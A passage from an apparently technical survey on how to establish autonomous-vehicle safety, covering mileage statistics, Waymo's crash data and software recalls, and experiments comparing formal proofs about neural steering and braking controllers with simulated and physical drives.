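In driverless service, nobody in the car can prevent a crash, so an operator can count crashes and injuries directly. The counts reflect the whole service, including maps, rules about where cars may go and remote staff. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes this point about Waymo in an interview, calling its service "highly automated" rather than autonomous because people support it behind the scenes (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). A developer has to judge the car safe before collecting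 any driverless miles, so data from those miles can confirm or refute a safety case but cannot support its first version.

### How many miles without an event

Suppose a harmful event happens at an average rate of r per mile. Divide n miles into k short stretches, each with a probability rn/k of containing the event. The probability that every stretch is free of it is (1 − rn/k)^k, which approaches exp(−rn) as the stretches get shorter. A record of n miles without an event excludes the rate r at 95% confidence when that probability is at most 0.05:

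exp(−rn) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 20 / r ≈ 3/r

A 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were r or higher, a clean record of this length would occur at most 5% of the time.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, made this consequence widely known. American roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a developer would need about 275 million miles without a death (3 / 0.0000000109) to show that its cars did better. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

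The distance falls in proportion as events become more frequent. The first three rates below are the human benchmarks that Waymo uses for the cities where it operates, and the last is the national death rate from 2016.

| Event | Human rate per million miles | Event-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash in which an airbag deploys | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
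| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |

These are minimum distances, and even a good car may fail the test. A car with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. After one death, the developer needs about 435 million miles in total to rule out a death rate as high as the human one. Ghalan and colleagues cite a much larger estimate of 6.62 billion test kilometres for a type of motorway with one fatal accident per 662 million km. The 3/r rule gives about 2 billion km there, but only if no fatal accident occurs. Over 6.62 billion km, human drivers would have about ten fatal accidents, and a car twice as safe would have about five.

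The calculation assumes that r stays constant, which requires stable software and stable driving conditions. Miles driven in dry Phoenix are weak evidence about driving in Boston snow, and miles driven before an update are evidence about different software. The calculation also assumes that events are independent, which is doubtful when every car in a fleet runs the same network, because one closed road can cause events in several cars in a single night.

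### Waymo's record through June 2026

Distance is a much smaller obstacle than it was in 2016. Quartz (2026) reported that Waymo had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver through March 2026. By the end of June, the total was 271.3 million. At that pace, roughly 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months.

Waymo counts the crashes involving its own cars that operators must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, including crashes that other drivers caused. The human benchmark comes from police records and mileage data for the counties where Waymo's cars drive, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts this benchmark to give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises it for injury crashes because NHTSA estimates that 32% of these crashes go unreported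 to the police.

On this basis, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the benchmark of 3.77. That is about 183 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals using the Poisson distribution for its crash rates and a binomial method for the percentage reductions. If the benchmark is treated as exact, chance variation in the 183 crashes gives a 95% interval of roughly 79 to 85% for the reduction. Waymo's cars had three crashes with a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected of human drivers. The interval for this reduction is wider, at roughly 85 to 99%, because there were so few crashes.

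Intervals of this kind do not account for errors in the benchmark. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the benchmark would fall to about 2.56 and the reduction to 74%, so the correction explains only a small part of the result. Crashes in which an airbag deployed, for which Waymo makes no such correction, also show a reduction of 82%.

The reduction varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent than the benchmark, while rear-end injury crashes were only 48% less frequent and made up almost half of Waymo's total. The intersection result has been stable. ScienceBlog's *Waymo Study Shows 96% Crash Reduction at Intersections* reports the same figure from a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles, with an interval of 87 to 99%.

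The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, independently compared Waymo's crash rate over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with that of human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the overall rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) lists results for three cities, and Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Austin was the exception.

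| City | Waymo: injury crashes, through June 2026 | Insurance Institute: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | More than human drivers |

San Francisco is Waymo's best city in one study but shows the smallest of the three improvements in the other. The studies count different crashes, cover different years and compare Waymo with different human drivers. Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times its benchmark for Phoenix. The studies' agreement supports the claim that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers overall, but it gives much less support to any particular percentage for one city.

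Waymo does not publish a separate comparison of fatal crashes because it has driven too few miles for a significant result. Its count of serious crashes includes fatal ones, so at most three of the crashes counted were fatal. The true number may be slightly higher, since Waymo leaves a case as "unknown" when it cannot obtain the police report. At the 2016 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. Even without any deaths, Waymo's mileage would therefore have fallen just short of the 275 million miles.

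A developer also cannot safely infer the death rate from the injury rate, because the reduction in crashes varies with severity. Waymo has therefore used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, replacing each driver in turn with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence about known kinds of fatal crash, but they depend on the simulator and cannot reveal kinds that only an automated car would cause.

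### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. The following spring, its cars repeatedly drove into construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's own account, lists one case in Phoenix on 11 April, five there on 19 April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. The Phoenix cars failed to recognise signs for closed ramps. The California cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane, because the software failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

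The 13 entries fell on only three days, so they were not independent. The same software encountered the same layout several times and made the same kind of mistake. Anyone who treats the entries as independent would overestimate how much can be learned from them about other construction sites.

Waymo restricted freeway driving, recalled the software and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. The new version was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when it suspected one. However, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In another incident, a car briefly used the shoulder to try to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from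 its freeways, and Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in every city. Sataua reports that Waymo continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

*Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) describes two recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over manual traffic control, where cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Rivers reports that the recalls appeared to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. Waymo had corrected the response to hand signals before it filed the recall. It had no final fix for closed lanes by the end of November and instead kept its driverless cars off freeways.

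Waymo said that none of the incidents had caused a collision or an injury, so they added nothing to its crash count. The count also covers only surface streets, but even one that included freeways could have hidden the problem. At the spring's pace, the fleet would have driven about 22 million miles between 1 October and 9 November. If all 11 entries into active work zones had ended in injury crashes, they would have added about 0.5 crashes per million miles to the existing rate of 0.67. The total would still have been almost 70% below the human benchmark.

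An average per mile weights each kind of situation by its probability in real use, known as the operational profile, so a rare situation has little effect on the average even if the car handles it badly. For road closures, a better measure is the share that the car enters. The 3/r rule applies to encounters as well as miles, so a developer needs about 300 correct responses in a row to exclude a failure rate of 1% and about 3,000 to exclude a rate of 0.1%. The encounters have to differ enough to count separately. Ten cars that pass the same cones on the same evening provide much less evidence than encounters with ten different closures.

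Flooded roads exposed another rare weakness. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* describes an empty Waymo car that encountered an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. NHTSA (2026) then acknowledged a recall of 3,791 driving systems, whose software might slow the car and then drive it into standing water. Road trials are most useful for finding situations that nobody has thought of, because a developer can stage a known hazard, such as a flood or a closed lane, on a track or build many versions of it in simulation.

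### What remains after a software update

Proofs about a network no longer apply after it is retrained, and even a slight change in one weight can break a proved bound. The small network from the discussion of proofs, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), has outputs between 0 and 1 for inputs from 0 to 2. If training changes the weight on the second unit from −1 to −0.9, the output at x = 2 becomes 2 − 0.9 = 1.1, outside the proved range. The developer has to run the proof again, but this may be quick. Ghalan and colleagues needed only minutes on one graphics processor to check 133 camera positions along an urban road. Developers can also repeat simulated tests, which take more computing, but they can't repeat 271 million miles of road driving for every release.

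Old miles can still count if the developer can show that the new version is not much worse. Suppose its event rate is at most c times the old rate. If the old version drove n₁ miles without an event and the new version has driven n₂, the probability of this clean record at a new rate r is at most:

exp(−r(n₁/c + n₂))

Each old mile therefore counts as 1/c of a new one. If c = 2, for example, 250 million old miles and 20 million new ones count as 125 + 20 = 145 million new miles. The old version's road record provides no information about c, so the developer has to justify its value with other evidence.

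Waymo's published comparison pools the miles from all its releases. The company argues that recent miles dominate because the fleet has grown, that splitting the data would make the results less certain, and that researchers also combine different products when they study technologies such as automatic emergency braking. These are good reasons for pooling when estimating how Waymo's service has affected crashes so far. Reimer objects that the software and vehicles keep changing, so it is hard to draw firm conclusions about the current cars from miles driven by earlier ones.

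A small calculation supports his objection. Suppose 250 million miles come from old releases with 0.67 injury crashes per million, and 20 million come from a new release with twice that rate. The pooled rate is about 0.72, still 81% below the benchmark, so it barely reflects the deterioration. An analyst who looked only at the new release would probably notice, because the expected number of injury crashes would be about 27 instead of 13. But for serious crashes, even a doubled rate would produce only about 0.4 expected events in 20 million miles. Waymo recognises the distinction and uses its safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough.

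Developers can look for evidence about c by replaying recorded drives with both versions and comparing the results. This tests the new version on many situations that happened on the road, including the old version's failures. But as with the replayed traffic in *DriveE2E*, the recording shows what would happen only until the new version makes a different choice. The developer may also have used the same recordings in training, which would make the new version look better than it is. Running the new version silently on the current fleet provides fresh situations, but it still cannot show where the new version's own driving would lead.

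A gradual release avoids both problems by letting the new version drive a few cars first. This reduces the harm from a bad update but provides few miles. If 5% of Waymo's fleet used a new version for two weeks at the spring's pace, those cars would drive about 0.4 million miles, half the distance that the 3/r rule requires even for injury crashes. At the autumn's rate of one closed-lane entry per 2 million miles, there would be about an 82% chance of seeing no such entry during the trial. This estimate assumes that the entries are independent, and clustering would make a miss more likely.

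Another approach is to discount old miles by a fixed fraction, and Bayesian statistics offers formal methods for doing so. A cautious discount protects against a moderate overall decline, but a single discount poorly describes a network that has improved in most situations and become much worse in one. Waymo's school-bus recall shows that updates can introduce specific faults. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* limits the defect to software from the release of 20 August 2025 until the release of 5 November, so no number of miles driven before August could have revealed it. A developer who wants to count old miles therefore needs to compare the versions separately on school buses, closed lanes, floods and every other situation where a failure could be serious.

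## Experiments in which verified neural controllers were driven

Researchers can test the assumptions behind a proof by driving the controller it describes. If the car does something the proof excludes, the model of the camera, the vehicle or the surroundings is probably wrong. Such experiments are rare, and the ones below used simulators, model cars and small robots. The GoMentum tests used a full-size car but included no formal proof about its software.

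### Steering in fog, at night and in low sun

Ghalan and colleagues offer the most direct comparison of proofs with drives. For each of their two simulated roads, they trained a large network with about 107,000 ReLU units and then trained two smaller ones to imitate it. One learned only from clear-weather images, and the other from a mixture of clear weather, fog, night and low sun.

To describe fog to the verifier, they rendered the same view twice from the same position, once clear and once foggy, and blended the two images:

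x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_fog − x_clear), for s from 0 to 1

A pixel with brightness 80 in the clear image and 140 in the foggy one has brightness 110 at s = 0.5. As in the haze formula, every pixel's brightness depends on a single number. The verifier divides the range of s into 16 pieces, bounds the steering on each piece and keeps the most extreme values. With only four pieces, one bound was 7% above the limit.

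The verifier repeats this calculation at positions along the route, 133 of them on the urban road. At each position, it bounds how far the disturbance can shift the network's steering from its output on the clear image. The strength s may differ between positions. Ghalan and colleagues certify the network if the average shift over the whole lap cannot exceed 0.84 degrees, the steering error that would use up the 0.668 m (2.19 ft) of room on each side of the car.

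The researchers did the driving before the verification. They drove three laps for each combination of network and condition, and counted a combination as a failure if the car left its lane. The table gives the greatest distance between the centre of the car and the centre of the lane.

| Network | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear images only (5,152 units) | 1.32 ft, certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
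| Highway, mixed images (15,456 units) | 0.37 ft, certified | 0.85 ft, certified | 0.54 ft, certified |
| Urban, clear images only (50,944 units) | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Urban, mixed images (101,888 units) | 1.95 ft, not certified | 1.00 ft, not certified | 2.19 ft, certified |

The table omits the four clear-weather cases, whose certificates are empty because the change from the clear image is zero by definition. Ten of the other 12 verdicts match the drives. All five certified cases stayed in lane, and five of the seven uncertified cases did not.

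The two mismatches concern the urban network trained on mixed images, in fog and at night. The researchers found specific combinations of strengths that pushed the network's average steering change 18% and 21% beyond the limit, so loose bounds did not cause the mismatches. These combinations, which the certificate must cover but the drives did not test, vary the fog or darkness from position to position in whatever way moves the steering furthest in one direction. A simulated lap has the same fog everywhere, and no constant strength broke the limit.

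Ghalan and colleagues point out that ten strengths at each of 133 positions give 10¹³³ combinations, far too many to drive. But finding the worst combination takes only 133 × 10 = 1,330 evaluations of the network. Because the recorded images are fixed, the strength at one position has no effect on the steering at another, so picking the worst strength at each position separately gives the largest average. Unlike this search, the proof also covers all the strengths between the ten.

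### Failures at intermediate strengths

The urban network trained only on clear images reacted most strongly to disturbances of intermediate strength. The table gives its average steering change as a multiple of the limit.

| Condition | Change at full strength | Worst constant strength | Change at that strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.69 | s = 0.41 | 1.01 |
| Low sun | 0.37 | s = 0.60 | 1.87 |

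A developer who had checked only the full-strength images would have certified the network in both conditions. This can happen because a network's output may not change steadily as a disturbance grows. For example, if the steering change at disturbance strength s is ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 0.5), it rises to 0.5 at s = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at s = 1, so a check at only s = 0 and s = 1 finds no change.

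These results do not explain why the car left its lane on every lap in both conditions, although Ghalan and colleagues say they do. The drives took place at full strength, where the average change was within the limit, and the car still left its lane. Meeting the limit therefore did not mean that the car would stay in its lane on the images it encountered, and the network missed certification because of other images. Similarly, on the highway, the network trained on clear images exceeded the limit in low sun only when the strength varied along the road, but the car left its lane in an ordinary drive. Three of the five correct predictions of failure thus depend on conditions that the drives did not include.

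The intermediate failures may still be real. Ghalan and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and plan to drive at these strengths. They must first decide what to render, because a half-strength blend differs from thinner fog. Suppose the full fog lets through 80% of the light from the nearby road and 10% from the distant road. Blending it equally with the clear image raises these figures to 90% and 55%. Fog of half the density would let through √0.8 ≈ 89% and √0.1 ≈ 32%, so the blend shows the distant road too clearly. Similarly, a blend of day and night combines weak sunlight with half-bright headlights. The network may also react differently to blends than to rendered fog, as it did with the abandoned haze formula.

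### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate covers only the recorded positions. The verifier used one image for every eighth steering decision, or one every 1.6 seconds (about 14 m). The proof does not cover the images in between or what the camera sees once the car has drifted to one side, so it soon stops applying if the car starts to drift off course.

It also measures change from the network's clear-weather steering, which may itself be poor. The urban network trained on mixed images strayed up to 1.30 ft from the lane's centre in clear weather, leaving 0.89 ft of room. If low sun pushed the car the same way at that point, the tolerable steering error would be only 0.84 × 0.89 / 2.19 ≈ 0.34 degrees. This network had a certificate for low sun, and in the drives it strayed by 2.19 ft, which equals the full room available to two decimal places.

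Averaging over a whole lap can hide a dangerous error in one place. The tightest bends on the urban road have a radius of about 25 m, so a right-angled bend is about 39 m long and contains roughly three recorded positions. If the steering were wrong by 10 degrees at those three positions and correct at the other 130, the average error would be 0.23 degrees, well within the limit. A constant 10-degree error would take a centred car out of its lane in about half a second. An equal error in the opposite direction on another bend would reduce the average to zero.

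Ghalan and colleagues averaged because the method rejected networks that drove well when they tested only the single worst image. Averaging over the time an error is supposed to persist would fit their derivation better, but it would require images at shorter intervals.

They set this time at 1.85 seconds, based on the steering errors at which cars began to leave the lane on the highway. The agreement in all six highway cases is therefore partly built in, much like the final agreement in the robot handover study. The urban road is a fairer test because the researchers reused the same value there, and four of the six verdicts matched. The highway verdicts hold over a range of values whose upper end is 1.7 times its lower end, but the intermediate fog failure is more sensitive to the choice. The limit is proportional to 1/T², so with 1.84 seconds instead of 1.85, the change of 1.01 would have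 fallen just within it.

The urban network in the table is also unlikely to be typical. Ghalan and colleagues trained 16 more networks on mixed images of that road, using two network sizes and eight random starting points for each size. None of the 16 passed in 83 laps under a stricter pass mark, and every network that reached the fog test failed it. A developer who retrained the successful network could easily end up with a worse one.

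The experiments used no physical car, so whether the results carry over from rendered fog to real fog remains untested. Testing this is difficult because the method needs a clear image and a foggy image taken from exactly the same position. The researchers considered a set of real photographs with matching views, but the pairs came from separate drives and differed in more than the weather.

### A proof that follows the car as it brakes

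*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) avoids both the fixed positions and the averaging. A car has to stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance from a 32 × 32 pixel camera image, and another sets the brakes 20 times a second. A third network replaces the camera by generating an image from the car's state and a few numbers that represent conditions such as lighting, so the images change as the modelled car approaches the obstacle.

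The researchers divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. For colour images, they proved that the car stops in time from every state in 4,677 cells and found a failure in 3,498. The other 1,825 remained unresolved after 550 hours of computing on a graphics processor, nearly all because the analysis had not reached them yet. For an earlier greyscale version of the problem, they settled every cell, proving 6,536 safe and finding a failure in 3,464. A cell with a failure may also contain safe starting states.

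These proofs apply to the generated images. Akinwande and colleagues' generator produced images closer to held-out CARLA frames than earlier generators did, but they state that no formal guarantee links it to the camera it replaces. They have not yet trained it on real camera data, which would be the first step towards a physical test. For colour images, they also replaced the original distance estimator with one that is easier to analyse. On held-out frames, the replacement had an average error of 0.38 m, compared with 0.17 m for the original type.

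### The F1/10 racing car

Physical experiments predate these simulations. In *Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) trained networks to steer a one-tenth-scale car through hallways with right-angled turns. The networks received distances from a lidar, a sensor that measures the distance to surfaces with lasers. The throttle was constant, and the car reached about 2.4 m/s.

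The researchers wanted to prove that the car, starting anywhere in a strip 20 cm wide, stays at least 0.3 m from the walls for 7 seconds, long enough to take one corner. Their model of the hallway computed each ray's length from the car's position and heading. Near a corner, a slight uncertainty in position can make it unclear which wall a ray hits, and the verification tool then has to follow each possibility separately. This made the surroundings much harder to analyse than the network, which accounted for only about 10% of the computing time.

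The lidar produces 1,081 rays per scan, but the tool could handle only about 40. For the largest input it managed, 41 rays, the researchers split the starting strip into 100 pieces. The tool took more than three hours per piece on average and had not finished two of them after 24 hours. It completed no proof for 61 rays.

The experiment tested twelve controllers with 21 rays each. The hallway had reflective surfaces, and a reflected ray makes it look as if there is no wall in that direction. Each controller did ten runs with most of these surfaces covered and ten with them uncovered. The table divides the results by training algorithm (DDPG or TD3) and by whether the verification tool had completed a proof for the controller.

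| Training algorithm | Proof | Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | Completed | 2 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DDPG | Not completed | 4 | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| TD3 | Completed | 5 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3 | Not completed | 1 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| All | | 12 | 109 of 120 | 76 of 120 |

Controllers with a completed proof were safe in 64 of 70 covered runs (91%), and the others in 45 of 50 (90%). These results do not support Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that verification was strongly correlated with safe driving. The researchers themselves noted that the crashes were spread evenly across the networks. The covered runs do support the weaker conclusion that the model of the lidar was fairly accurate when few rays were reflected. They also show that a controller can drive well without a completed proof.

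Even with the surfaces covered, the verified controllers hit a wall in six of their 70 runs, although the proofs had ruled out coming within 0.3 m of one. The researchers blamed the crashes on the lidar faults that remained.

With the surfaces uncovered, controllers with proofs were safe in 47 of 70 runs (67%) and those without in 29 of 50 (58%). The training algorithm explains the difference. TD3 controllers were safe in 54 of 60 uncovered runs and DDPG controllers in only 22 of 60, and most of the proofs happened to concern TD3 controllers. Among the DDPG controllers, the two with proofs did worse than the four without, and one of the two crashed in all ten runs. There are too few controllers to conclude that proofs make controllers less safe, especially since repeated runs of one controller are not independent, but this experiment gives no reason to prefer a controller because it has a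 proof.

The effort a proof required may be more informative. The tool could verify the five TD3 controllers with the starting strip divided into pieces 0.5 cm wide, but the two DDPG controllers needed pieces of 0.2 cm. Ivanov and colleagues interpret the need for smaller pieces as a sign that a network is sensitive to its inputs, and these two controllers did badly when rays went missing. The evidence is weak because piece size and training algorithm split the controllers into the same two groups. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) similarly proposes using the size of the region in which a controller passes statistical checks as an indicator of its quality before deployment.

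The failed assumption was that each ray measures the distance to a wall. Once the researchers knew this, they could reproduce the problem in simulation by deleting five rays near the corner.

| Controller | Safe simulated runs with missing rays | Safe physical runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 units per layer, first controller | 24% | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 units per layer, second controller | 51% | 4 of 10 |
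| TD3, 64 units per layer, first controller | 75% | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 units per layer, first controller | 83% | 9 of 10 |

The controllers ranked in nearly the same order in simulation as in the trials. This part of the study is a good example of corroboration, because the physical runs exposed a false assumption and the simulation then confirmed the likely cause. However, the researchers could not train a network that coped with the missing rays, so they had no improved controller to verify.

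*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) takes another approach to sensor errors on a racing car of the same size. It uses collected data to bound the car's perception error as a function of the car's position and heading, then computes a set of reachable states at 95% confidence. The bound can account for reflections if the data include them, but it isn't guaranteed to hold in a hallway with shinier walls than those in the data.

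### PiCar and position from outside the vehicle

Ivanov and colleagues trained their networks first and tried to verify them afterwards. Sun and Shoukry (2021), in *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, restricted the training so that the finished network had to be safe. Their method relies on the fact that a ReLU network is made up of linear rules, each of which applies in one region of the input space. It has four steps:

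1. Divide the vehicle's possible positions and headings into cells, and the possible linear steering rules into groups. One simulated example had 552 cells and 160 groups.
2. For each cell and group, compute every state the vehicle could reach in one step.
3. Discard the groups that could lead to a collision.
4. Train a small network for each cell, and adjust its last layer so that its steering rules stay within a permitted group.

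In simulation, the researchers compared the restricted networks with networks that learned from the same data without these restrictions. Each unrestricted network, including one with three layers of 128 units, hit an obstacle from some starting states, while the restricted networks avoided the obstacles from the same states.

Sun and Shoukry also tried the method on PiCar, a small robotic vehicle with an onboard Raspberry Pi computer. It drove "multiple loops" around a track without breaking the safety requirement. They do not say how many loops, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the trial. The computed sets included a margin for errors in the vehicle model, but the successful loops do not show that the real error always stays within that margin.

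A Vicon motion-capture system, which tracks objects with cameras around the room, measured PiCar's state and supplied it to the network. The experiment therefore did not test onboard sensing, the part that failed on the racing car. Cars on public roads have no motion-capture system, but researchers still use one in experiments. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) describes a small car with a learned safety filter. Its lidar updated only seven times a second and lost track of the car's position at higher speeds, so the researchers used a Vicon system instead.

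The division into cells also makes the method hard to apply to larger vehicles. In a test with a simple artificial system, Sun and Shoukry needed 69 cells for two state variables and 17,664 for ten. The time to work out which cells lead to which rose from less than a second to 2.7 hours. A camera image has thousands of variables, so the method would need a separate component, with a proven limit on its error, to turn images into a position and heading.

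### A Lego road without a completed proof

In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) tried to verify a network that works directly on camera images. They built a road from Lego plates and collected 385 pictures by placing a JetBot, a small robot with a camera, at various points along it. Their network has about 234,000 parameters and estimates the centre of the road from a greyscale image of 112 × 112 pixels. This estimate determines the robot's motor commands.

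They wanted to prove that slight changes in an image move the estimate only slightly. None of the tools succeeded:

- α,β-CROWN could not handle a network that outputs coordinates instead of classes, unless someone modified the tool.
- Reluplex and another tool, BaB, did not support some of the network's operations.
- nnenum stopped with an error.
- ERAN ran for five seconds and gave an inconclusive answer.

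A sixth tool, NNV, did compute output ranges. When each input could change by 0.001, the computed range for the horizontal estimate was 9 to 107 on an image 112 pixels wide. With changes of 0.01, the range covered the whole image. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey level in an ordinary digital photograph.

Bounds can be much wider than the true range of outputs, so these ranges do not show that the network is sensitive to small changes, although Bukhari and colleagues took them as a sign that it is. They also trained a second version with the robustness requirement in its training objective. It did better on images chosen to mislead it, but its computed ranges were no narrower. The study reports no drives with a verified network, so it tested no assumption about the road or the robot.

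The contrast with the CARLA study shows how much a network's design affects whether it can be verified. The Lego network contains max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small patch and which many verification tools handle badly. Ghalan and colleagues used only operations their verifier supports, and they let one number vary instead of 12,544 separate pixels. Verification tools have also improved since 2024.

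### Camera and lidar experiments since 2025

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, came closer to a proof for a physical car controlled from camera images. Their F1Tenth car, also one tenth of normal size, followed lanes in a miniature city. As in the braking study, a generative network replaced the camera in the proof. For a given starting state, the verifier checks that the car stays in its lane for K steps whatever images the generator produces.

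The researchers did not attempt this for every possible starting state. They drew N states at random and counted the number V for which the proof succeeded. With confidence 1 − δ, the probability that a new random start is safe for K steps is then at least:

V/N − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

The sample had 2,000 states. At 95% confidence, the term after the minus sign is √(ln 40 / 4,000) ≈ 0.03. If 1,900 of the 2,000 proofs succeeded, for example, at least 92% of random starts would be safe. The guarantee is therefore strict for images but only statistical for starting states. It applies only if the car's starting states in use follow the same distribution as the sample.

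The strict part depends on the strong assumption that every view the real camera could capture lies within a fixed distance ε of some image the generator can produce. Ma and colleagues adapted a generator from CARLA using only 400 hand-labelled photographs of the miniature city. Each generated image has 8 × 16 greyscale pixels, or 128 values. The researchers justify the assumption by appealing to sufficient training data and a sufficiently flexible generator, but they give no measured ε for the miniature city.

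They also scored the controllers by how close each kept the car to the centre of the lane and did not report how often the physical car left it, so the physical results cannot be compared directly with the guarantee. A direct test would start the car from fresh random states, count lane departures within K steps and check whether the rate is compatible with the bound. Photographs taken in new light could show whether the generator covers what the camera records.

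In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) keep images out of the proof. They tested their method on several robots, including a wheeled indoor robot called Stretch. A large model converts an image and a written instruction into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 units takes this list and 11 lidar distances and outputs the action. The verifier analyses only the small network and allows the list to take any values in that range, so a mistake by the large model cannot invalidate the result.

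The verifier marks regions of the small network's inputs as safe. Its guarantee is statistical, meaning that with a chosen probability, violations make up at most a small share of the marked regions. Outside these regions, safety depends on a separate check that replaces unsafe actions while the robot runs. With this check in place, the controllers committed no safety violations in any of the three test environments. The researchers then moved the indoor controller and the check from simulation to the physical Stretch robot without retraining.

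Both the proof and the check depend on accurate lidar distances. Corsi and colleagues' method tolerates any error in the large model's interpretation of an image, but a reflective surface like those in Ivanov's hallway could make an obstacle disappear from the 11 distances. The small network could then drive into the obstacle while still behaving as verified.

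## Combining the three kinds of evidence into one claim

A proof about a controller shows that the vehicle is safe if certain assumptions A hold. In a combined safety case, simulation and road trials have to show that A is true. A might concern the accuracy of the camera model, the response of the brakes and the speed of other road users.

### Doubt about the assumptions

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on A. Call each situation in which the vehicle has to act correctly, such as one bend, a demand. The proved regions cover 90% of demands, and the vehicle never fails there if A holds. It fails once in 10,000 of the remaining demands. A is false with probability 0.001, and the calculation pessimistically assumes that the vehicle then always fails. The probability of failure on the next demand is at most:

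0.999 × (0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.0001) + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 0.00101

About 99% of this bound comes from doubt about A. Extending the proof from 90% to 99% of demands would lower the bound by less than 1%, while halving the doubt about A would nearly halve it. This developer should therefore test the assumptions before extending the proof.

Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, give the general rule. If α is the doubt that would remain with A certainly true, then:

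P(claim false, given the evidence) ≤ α × P(A true) + P(A false)

In one example, a protection system handles 4,603 test demands without failing, which gives 99% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. If the assessor is only 99% sure that the test demands represent real use, the total doubt roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%. More testing of the same kind can't bring the total below 1%, because the doubt about whether the demands are representative remains. A successful proof leaves no doubt if its assumptions hold (α = 0), so all the doubt lies in the assumptions.

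The 0.001 in the invented example could mean that A fails on one demand in 1,000, with failures scattered over the fleet's driving, where a long trial would reveal them. It could also mean that the assessor is 99.9% sure that A always holds, leaving a 1 in 1,000 chance that the proof describes the wrong vehicle, an error every car in the fleet would share. The bound for the next demand is 0.00101 in both cases, but under the second meaning the observed failure rate would be either about 0.00001 or possibly far higher.

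The bound assumes that the vehicle always fails when A is false, which may be too pessimistic. If the vehicle failed on only one in 100 of those demands, the bound would fall to about 0.00002. A developer who wants to use the lower figure needs test runs that deliberately break A. On the F1/10 racing car, the verified controllers failed in about a third of runs when reflections broke the assumption about lidar.

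Trials can support A even without crashes, because engineers can measure many of the assumptions directly. For example, the logs show when a sensing error exceeds its allowed limit, even if the car doesn't crash. By the 3/r rule, about 3,000 sufficiently varied demands without a violation support a violation rate of at most 0.001. That rate would still be far too high for a car. At one demand per mile, the failure bound of 0.00101 allows 1,010 failures per million miles, whereas human drivers in Waymo's cities have 3.77 injury crashes over that distance.

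### Adding up cells of the input space

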